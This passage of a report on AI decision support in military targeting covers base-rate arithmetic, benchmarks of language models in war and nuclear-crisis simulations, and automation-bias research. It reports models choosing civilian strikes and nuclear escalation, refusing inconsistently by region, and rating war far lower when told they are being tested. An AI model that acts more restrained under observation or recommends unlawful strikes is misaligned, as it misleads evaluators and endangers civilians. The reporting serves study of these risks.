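Data can also mislead even when conditions have not changed. A unit with a bad radio link sends few reports of its own position, while a single busy sensor can send a huge number of reports from one valley. The enemy units that hide best appear least in the data. A map with many detections in the north and few in the south may therefore mainly reflect where the drones flew, rather than where the enemy is.

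Bias is a systematic and unfair tilt for or against particular groups. *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes two ways it leads to harm. In one, software marks civilians as threats. Its developers may have treated prepaid phone cards as a sign of membership in an armed group, although migrant workers use them too. Or they may have treated groups of men with rifles as fighters, although the men may be hunting or celebrating. The danger is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because developers then have to guess which behaviour identifies them.

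Software can also fail to detect civilians at all. If the training images contain few people in wheelchairs, a tool that counts civilians near a target may leave them out. In the warehouse case, that omission could keep the strike from reaching the higher authority who should review it. Bruun and Bo drew on interviews and an expert workshop, so they can explain how these errors arise but not how common they are. They also point out that the obvious remedy, representing the local population better, requires an army to collect more information about it, which means more surveillance.

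An enemy can cause errors on purpose, even if no part of the software malfunctions. If an armed group guessed that the software in the warehouse case looked for night-time visits, it could move its rockets at noon in flour vans and send empty lorries to a school after dark.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models make military plans when information is missing or contradictory. It gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from armed conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored their plans from 0 to 1 on the choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40 percent of the information missing, and 0.48 when conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources replaced 40 percent of the facts. The models tended to follow one version and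 ignore the contradiction, which a careful officer would have flagged. The researchers placed the contradictions at random, so they did not test how the models would handle a competent deceiver, who would plant falsehoods that agree with one another.

### Scores and base rates

Detection software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of labels that are correct, so that eight in ten buildings scored 0.8 as weapons stores are weapons stores. Scores that were calibrated on test data may not be calibrated in the field, because when field data differ from test data (a distribution shift), accuracy can fall while the scores stay high. The meaning of a score also depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the property the system looks for.

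In a hypothetical example, a town has 100,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are fighters. A classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 fighters and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. Only 47.6 percent of the 1,890 people flagged are fighters, so a flagged person is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter.

Let *b* be the base rate (the share of the population who are fighters), *s* the share of fighters that the classifier finds and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who are fighters is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If *s* and *f* stay the same, this share depends only on the base rate.

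| Fighters among 100,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |

Developers often test a classifier on a set of examples split evenly between the two kinds. The bottom row shows the result of such a test, where 99 percent of the flags are right. An army that uses the same program to search the town gets the second row, even though nobody has lied and the classifier has not got worse. The classifier is still right about 98,910 of the 100,000 people in the town, which is close to 99 percent, but most of those are civilians it correctly ignored.

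A second source, like a second reviewer, helps most if its errors are independent of the first's. If staff check all 1,890 flagged people against an unrelated source with the same error rates, about 810 fighters and 10 civilians remain. Nearly 99 percent of the list is now correct, but the check also removes another 90 fighters. Accuracy also depends on the scope of use. The same classifier may be a reasonable aid when used on 2,000 people whom informants have already named, but using it to search the whole town produces a list of mostly innocent people.

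The arithmetic assumes that somebody knows who the fighters are. In a war nobody has that list, and the labels used for training come from earlier intelligence, which had errors of its own. The true rates *s* and *f* are therefore uncertain as well. (Reported error rates from actual campaigns are best read together with the number of targets that software proposed.)

Face recognition software can produce many false matches even at a low error rate if it searches a large enough collection of images. According to Wood and colleagues, Clearview AI offered Ukraine a system built on what the company said were 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and the system's reliability remains unclear. If such software wrongly matched one image in a million, a search of the whole collection would return 10,000 false matches.

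### Predictions about people and power grids

A forecast can fail even if the model is sound and the data are clean, because some uncertainty is irreducible. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. After thousands of flips, an observer knows very precisely that heads comes up half the time but still cannot predict the next flip. Predicting where an enemy will move is harder still. As in rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who suspects what the forecast is has a reason to do something else. More computing power cannot remove this uncertainty, though a Russian text they quote expects AI to end up "eliminating uncertainty" in the assessment of a situation.

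Weather forecasting is about the best case for prediction, because meteorologists have dense measurements, long records and well-understood physics. Even so, their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Forecasters of revolts have none of these advantages. They may have millions of social media posts, but they have at most hundreds of uprisings to learn from, and the people who post may not represent the population. Developers sometimes add simulated examples, which help only as far as the simulation is accurate. Simulations of a missile's path can be accurate because engineers understand the mechanics and can fire test shots.

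Validating a model of combat means comparing its forecasts with the outcomes of fights that its makers did not use to build it. This is difficult because nobody can rerun a battle under a different plan, and the battles on record differ in terrain, weapons and morale. A 2022 literature review, which Probasco and colleagues cite, found that few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Commanders still receive models that have not been. Such a model may be useful for making planners write down their assumptions, but no record of accurate forecasts supports its estimate of a "70 percent chance of success".

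The wording of a forecast affects how much a reader will infer from it. Probasco and colleagues contrast a display that gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that reports that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same three warning signs. They prefer the second because it describes a record and leaves the inference to the reader. The second is better, but it should also include the number of cases, since nine cases out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 percent to almost 100. The paper's title alludes to Croesus, the king of Lydia, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did, and who destroyed his own.

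*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) shows how a forecast of an opponent can go wrong. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers and forecast each other's next move before choosing their own. Payne scored moves on a scale where 450 is the first tactical use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts had an average bias of only 6 points, but when it underestimated its opponent, it did so by an average of 172 points. In one game, its forecast cited five turns in which GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced, and predicted more conventional fighting. GPT-5.2 instead used nuclear weapons on that turn, which was the last before a deadline. The forecast was reasonable given GPT-5.2's earlier moves, but the earlier turns had included no deadlines. Intelligence analysts have long made the same kind of mistake, though the figures here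 do not carry over to forecasts about people because the opponent was another language model.

Harm to civilians is harder to predict than the physical effects of a strike, but easier to predict than the political ones. *Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Software can model the load on the grid, estimate how long a strike would leave each district without power, and trace the effect on water pumps and hospitals. Electricity companies already use comparable models, although the details of the military ones are mostly secret. But the databases omit the ways people adapt during a war, such as repairing cables with whatever they have, sharing generators and bringing in food by informal routes. A strike that closes one of these routes may do serious harm that the model cannot register. The model's output,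 a number of days and a shaded map, looks more exact than an officer's rough guess even when it is based on a grid that no longer exists.

### Language models that propose strikes

A recommended plan can also be unlawful or reckless even when it rests on accurate facts. Language models now draft courses of action, which are alternative plans for a commander to compare. The models also state falsehoods fluently, and the reasons they give for a recommendation may have had nothing to do with how they arrived at it.

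*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what such models would choose to attack in 90 simulated crises, 30 each for GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, six copies of one model led six unnamed countries through 14 turns of an air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each copy chose three actions a turn from a menu of 30, and a separate model summarised what had happened. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as railway stations and power plants, and five on targets that Drinkall classed as purely civilian (a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city).

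Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian targets, which violate the rule of distinction, and those on dual-use targets, which may be lawful after a careful assessment. Each of these targets also had a fixed casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a residential city as 221. These values are for comparing models, not forecasting real deaths.

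| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The region made little difference. The average casualty value of a dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models selected more harmful strikes as the crisis went on.

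These percentages should be read alongside the total number of actions, which is 252 per run (six leaders taking three actions in each of 14 turns). A player choosing from the menu at random would hit 42 civilian targets per run, while LLaMA-3.1 hit between three and four. The models clearly tended to avoid such targets but sometimes chose them. The labels were unambiguous, so a model that selected "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a military target. Drinkall concedes that a menu with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the simulation left out the uncertainty of real intelligence. There was also no human comparison group, so nobody knows how officers or students would have behaved with the same menu.

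Li and colleagues tested newer models in January and February 2026 and looked at the law more closely. Their scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military objectives next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 percent of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85 percent. They also tested three small models that run on a laptop, which a unit in the field might need if it loses its connection to a data centre. These complied at between 31 and 38.5 percent of the points. Compressing the small models to save memory lowered compliance further, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 31 to 7.5 percent.

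The small models and the large commercial models also committed different kinds of violation. Small models recommended strikes on hospitals without any sign of having recognised their protected status. The large commercial models made subtler mistakes, for example in weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. A legal adviser would presumably reject a plan to strike a hospital immediately, but a plan with a subtler mistake looks like competent staff work. A better model may therefore leave its users with errors that are rarer but harder to find.

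A model's refusals were a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 declined 8 percent, yet Claude's answers complied with the law more often. Every commercial model refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. Staff therefore could not assume that a question was legally harmless just because a model answered it.

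The results call for caution because the three language models that graded the answers were also among the nine tested. They graded with checklists written by experts in military law. Majority voting limits the bias if a model favours its own answers, but does not rule it out.

### Escalation in simulated crises

Research on whether language models would make a crisis worse began with a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, whose code Drinkall later adapted. They had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, lead eight invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at the start, sometimes abruptly and in ways that were hard to predict. It adds that peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones, but that most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear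 attack. Those models are long obsolete, and researchers have since asked whether better ones behave differently.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. In 95 percent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model conceded or withdrew, though some reduced the violence.

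Time pressure sharply changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every one. With a deadline, it won three quarters of its games, and two games ended in all-out nuclear war. Both times, it had chosen a lower level of escalation, but a random accident built into the game raised it to the highest level. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called the model safe, but real crises tend to have deadlines.

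Parts of the simulation's design pushed towards escalation. Some prompts included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, or described the leader as unpredictable. The accidents, which occurred in 86 percent of the games, only ever raised the level of violence. The simulation also left out restraints on a leader such as a family, a parliament or a general who might refuse an order.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a format closer to advice. The researchers, who work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that sells a military chatbot, asked eight models to recommend one option from a fixed list in 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country in the leading role and added some sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000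 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of answers.

Part of the gap between that result and nuclear use in 95 percent of Payne's games comes from counting per answer rather than per game. A game lasted about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, and one nuclear strike among those roughly 32 choices counted as nuclear use. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of a strike, nearly half of all games would include one. The rest of the gap presumably reflects Payne's prompts, the accidents in his games and the way each side reacted to the other's last move. The rate per answer is relevant to a staff that consults a model once, but a staff that consults it every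 hour through a long crisis should care more about the rate per game.

Jensen and colleagues also tested whether a model gives the same advice each time by running every prompt five times and changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once cannot tell how much the answers would vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

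Advice also depended on the country that received it. The models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, against about 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sound, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes referred to them. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

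The newest experiment raises a doubt about all the others, because the models answered differently when told they were being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each prompt forecast the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as either high or low. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the ratings fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

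The reasons behind the answers also shifted. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12, mainly because success and public support lost weight. The weight of civilian victims showed no clear general increase. Chupilkin does not take this as evidence of deception, and the cue was unusually blunt. But models may recognise a test without being told, and if they do, laboratory tests could show more restraint than the same models would show in a military headquarters.

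### From a simulation to a headquarters

In most of these experiments the model played a head of state, with nobody to overrule it. A planning cell uses such software for smaller jobs, like drafting three options for moving a brigade, and several people read the result before anyone acts on it. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models do give recommendations, but the format allows only one question and a fixed list of answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers, usually to combine options or to attach conditions of the kind real advice would contain.

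Military products also differ from the public models inside them. They add their own instructions, documents and tools, and sometimes further training, any of which could make the advice better or worse. Jensen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the configured system, which outsiders cannot do with Maven. The models also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all have successors, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models than any in these experiments, including Chupilkin's. Each figure applies to a particular version and is weak evidence about the next one.

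The lack of a human baseline is a more serious problem. Jensen and colleagues cite one comparison with people, a wargame between the United States and China in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Human players also sometimes use nuclear weapons in wargames, so a rate of 17 or 67 percent is hard to judge without more such comparisons.

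Simulations work well for comparing models under equal conditions and for finding influences that should not matter. The order of the options, a repeated question and a sentence about testing all changed the models' recommendations on whether to go to war, though none of them should have. This finding does not depend on how realistic the scenarios were. An army could run the same checks on a system before buying it. The checks would not show how many bad recommendations would turn into bad orders, since that depends on the people who read them.

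### Mistakes that software could catch

Military staffs made targeting errors long before AI, and Bruun and Bo acknowledge that bias is an old problem in armed forces. Tired analysts miss things, and planners grow attached to their plans. A fair test would compare a staff using the software with the same staff working without it. Hardly any public data exist for such a comparison, because armies do not publish the error rates of their manual procedures.

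Some tools look for mistakes in human work. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, a program of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, which aims to challenge analysts' conclusions and help them make better use of evidence. If such a tool objects to a sound report, an analyst loses ten minutes, whereas a civilian may die if a tool that proposes targets mistakes them for a fighter.

The best figures on using software to check plans come from a side experiment by Li and colleagues. They had five language models classify 27 recommended plans as lawful or unlawful, then compared the results with the verdicts of human legal experts. The models agreed with the humans in 89 percent of cases on average when given a checklist that experts had written for the task, and in 71 percent without it. With the checklist, the models also labelled lawful plans as unlawful less often, in 6 percent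 of cases instead of 20.

Twenty-seven plans is a very small sample, and other language models wrote them. The reported percentages also imply that about half of the plans were unlawful. If unlawful plans are much rarer in a real headquarters, most of the alarms could be false, for the same reason that most of the flagged people in the invented town were civilians. That may be tolerable if a false alarm only means that a lawyer checks the plan again, as long as there are not so many that the lawyer stops checking.

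A model can also check its own draft. When Li and colleagues had models reason at length before answering, legal compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. They suggest that telling a model to list three legal constraints before proposing any plan could serve as a version that takes less computation. This fits their finding that models that failed to mention a constraint tended to violate it.

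Geairon's substation may be the strongest case for the software. A planner with an hour to decide may know that the power will fail but may not work out that the pumps depend on it and that a hospital depends on the pumps. Once a model has traced that chain, the staff can choose another target or time of day. The same model will miss the borrowed generator and the unmarked road, which someone who knows the town could point out.

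## Why people follow or misread a recommendation

Someone who knows the town can correct a model's mistake about the pumps only if the staff ask, and staff looking at a finished map may see no reason to ask. Psychologists divide mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) and errors of omission (missing something the machine did not flag). In the warehouse case, an analyst who opens a target folder only because of a high score risks an error of commission. An analyst who overlooks the bakers' flour vans because the software marked only night-time lorries makes an error of omission.

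*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, so a bad outcome does not prove bias. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and its user has no other evidence, the user is justified in always following it, despite the five mistakes. A check is worth making if *pcH* is greater than *K*, where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, *H* is the harm the mistake would do, and *K* is the burden of the check, including any harm from the delay. Suppose one recommendation in 50 is wrong and a half-hour check catches four mistakes in five. A hundred checks then take 50 hours and prevent 1.6 mistakes on average. That is worth the time to prevent strikes on the wrong house, but not to prevent parked cars from being mislabelled.

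People can also trust a good system too little, a tendency called algorithm aversion. They reject its output in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the system is reliable. Loss of skill is a separate problem, because people who want to check the system's output may no longer know how.

### An imperfect aid in a flight simulator

The classic experiment, reported by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge went into the red. For half of them, an aid announced these events.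 It was right about 88 of the 100 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 not announced | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 announced wrongly | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

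Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistake by glancing at the gauge or map. According to Aviation Today (2000), the gap between the two groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

The totals are more favourable to the aid. It added about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it was not. On those figures, the aid was worth having unless the mistakes it caused were at least 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. An aid might keep a targeting staff from missing a rocket launcher but lead them to strike a family. A missed launcher can kill people too, so the relative harm is debatable, but a higher overall score clearly doesn't settle whether an aid is worth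 having.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. An officer who expresses scepticism about software may therefore still follow it when busy. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The errors of commission could occur because people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or because they never look at it. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The students learned how reliable each source was, then chose which engine to shut down. On average they showed no preference for the computer and usually went with the more reliable source. A similar scenario about a car gave the same average result. Bias seems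 to come mainly from not looking, at least when people have been told how reliable their sources are, but nobody can give a targeting staff a reliability figure for its informant.

Skitka tested 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, and the pairs missed as many unannounced events and obeyed as many wrong instructions as the people working alone did. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, but most people in a headquarters are busy with other tasks too. The result supports the doubt raised earlier about using the number of reviewers as a measure of control.

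### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn studied a task closer to a military decision, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Some participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively, others that testing was still under way. The experiment randomized whether the advice was correct.

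Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding.

Their curve describes reliance, but it is less clear that it describes bias, because it counts changes to a right answer together with changes to a wrong one. In the practice rounds, participants also got only 53 percent right when choosing between two answers, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. There is also little data at the expert end of the curve, since only 25 people answered both questions about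 AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9 percent. Only about half the advice was wrong, so the shares of wrong advice that each group followed were roughly twice as high. After adjustment for knowledge of AI, skill at the task and other differences, these shares were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

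The cadets' trust was also close to what justified trust should look like. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

Both groups seemed to reject correct advice far more often, in about 44 and 45 percent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues read this as algorithm aversion, but their counts suggest a simpler explanation. The cadets had about 520 easy rounds with AI advice, and the comparison covers 516, so it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was right would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figure for wrong advice does not have this problem.

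The cadets' lower error rate may have causes other than military education. They were already better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the civilians, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI. Adjusting for measured skill and knowledge helps but cannot remove every difference between people who choose West Point and those who don't. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, which may be the more common kind in an office that screens drone video.

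### Soldiers and officers

The largest military study points away from automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a real decision support system for targeting. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause much collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Findings from an Australian project, in which participants faced moral decisions in realistic battlefield simulations, are compatible with this. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded that people may not always give any weight to a system's data.

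These results need not contradict Skitka's. A soldier who gets one proposed strike, labelled as coming from an AI, and has time to think is in much the same position as the students with the engine scenario, who also showed no general bias. The students who obeyed wrong instructions were steering with a joystick at the same time. Targeting staff work under both conditions. A validation board discussing one folder resembles the soldiers in the experiment, while an analyst in the tenth hour of screening video resembles the students with the joystick. The board is therefore likely to be averse to the AI's advice and the analyst to be biased towards it, and the board's caution would come too late to recover anything the analyst had missed.

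Researchers have mostly asked senior officers for their opinions of AI, which are easier to measure than how the officers use it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine hypothetical AI systems that differed in precision, degree of human control, purpose, civilian deaths, regulation and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, 0.59 under full autonomy, and 0.47 for systems with the highest civilian death toll. International regulation raised trust compared with no regulation, but whether China or Russia used the same technology had no effect on trust.

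These officers have the age and experience of people who run a targeting process, which the students and cadets lack. But the survey told them how many civilians the system had killed and how much it had helped the mission, and a commander has to decide before knowing either. Lushenko presents the results as evidence on strategic decisions, although the officers read about Army forces using a new technology in a large war and had no recommendation to accept or reject. He also acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. The students' low opinion of their flight aid is another reason not to infer behavior from such ratings.

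None of these experiments followed a staff working as a team with the same tool for weeks while a commander waited on them. The Israeli experiments come closest to real staff work in their equipment and participants, and Skitka's come closest in their monotony and divided attention.

### Conditions that discourage checking

When the workload is heavy, an analyst who stops to check one recommendation neglects others. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Time pressure also limits checking. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they had less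 time and the aircraft was also better hidden, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

Mistakes are harder to catch when a system does not explain its output. An analyst who receives a score of 0.8 with no reasons can accept or reject it but cannot check how the system reached it. People are also less likely to check a system with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Making a system more accurate may therefore reduce its mistakes but make people less likely to catch those that remain.

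Rank can discourage checking, because a junior analyst who holds up a nomination has to explain the delay to a superior. Making people accountable does not reliably solve this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly scenarios with faulty automation and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable, though, double-checked more and erred less. The pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, so an after-action interview may not reveal what someone checked. A Modern War Institute essay describes flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They followed the cues more often than crews with a paper checklist, and they talked less with each other before deciding. Sometimes an organisation's standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its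 accuracy warrants. In such cases, Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the senior people who wrote the procedures.

How options are framed affects decisions even when the facts stay the same. Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the dangers of decision support, along with action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment, 72 percent of people chose a programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives, but only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 would die. A screen that lists five ways to strike a building presents the decision as how to strike it rather than whether to.

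Software can also frame a decision by removing options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. Depending on the group, an AI left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one. People with a single option felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Accuracy also improved only with a single option, so narrowing the choice to two brought no measurable gain in safety. Participants could also reject every option but did so in under 2 percent of decisions.

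The final emergency adds a twist, because every action led to a crash. Participants with several options felt more responsible for an accident that none of those options would have prevented. Their sense of responsibility followed the appearance of choice. An officer who may only approve or refuse a single nomination is closest to the group with one option. Adding three poor alternatives to the screen might make that officer feel responsible again without giving any more control. (What an officer feels does not determine who is legally responsible.)

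### The Patriot, the Vincennes and Petrov

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Eleven days later, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in organisations that favoured the automatic settings.

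The Tornado's crew died because soldiers trusted a wrong classification, but it is harder to say that the soldiers were biased. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. The aircraft gave no reply to the electronic query that identifies friends, and the battery had no working link to the wider network that might have corrected the classification. Almost everything the soldiers could see was consistent with it. The one simple check was to wait, since the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting seemed dangerous because they believed that a missile was coming at them, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

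Better information about base rates would have helped the soldiers. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles, so even if aircraft were rarely misclassified as missiles, those errors could account for a large share of the alarms. The soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but they had no second source of information and no reason to doubt the one they had.

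On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. This happened during a gunfight with Iranian boats and after warnings about Iranian fighters, and the US Navy's investigators thought that stress had led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as harmful algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's investigation supports a slightly different explanation, because the crew misread Aegis and there is little sign that they distrusted it.

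About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch, which was enough time to recheck its altitude. The captain had full authority, but he acted on what his crew called out, and the correct information on board did not reach him. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain of a nearby frigate had judged it to be no threat, but neither of them commanded the ship. More trust in the machine would have saved the passengers only if someone had also read it correctly. A display that showed "climbing" in words might have helped more than telling the crew to trust the machine.

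Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings. Petrov later said that he had never been certain, but that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, knew that the system was new and imperfect, and had no confirmation of the launches from other observers.

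Petrov had only minutes to decide, though more than the Patriot crew. He had the advantage of knowing, from outside the system, how a war would probably start and how the satellites could fail. In effect he reasoned from a base rate, because a five-missile attack was so unlikely that even a good detector's alarm was probably false. He had no authority over Soviet missiles, but his report would shape what his superiors believed. By his own account, the protocol favoured the computer's readings, and he thought colleagues with a purely military education would have passed the warning on. His superiors later reprimanded him for gaps in his log.

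Holding Petrov up as a model is risky. His decision was sound because of the evidence he had, but it would have looked like algorithm aversion if the missiles had been real. An army that tells its officers to "be like Petrov" without giving them comparable evidence is asking them to guess. The drone operator who sees one grey roof and a score of 0.8 has neither a second sensor nor years of experience with the software's mistakes.

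### What explanations and training change

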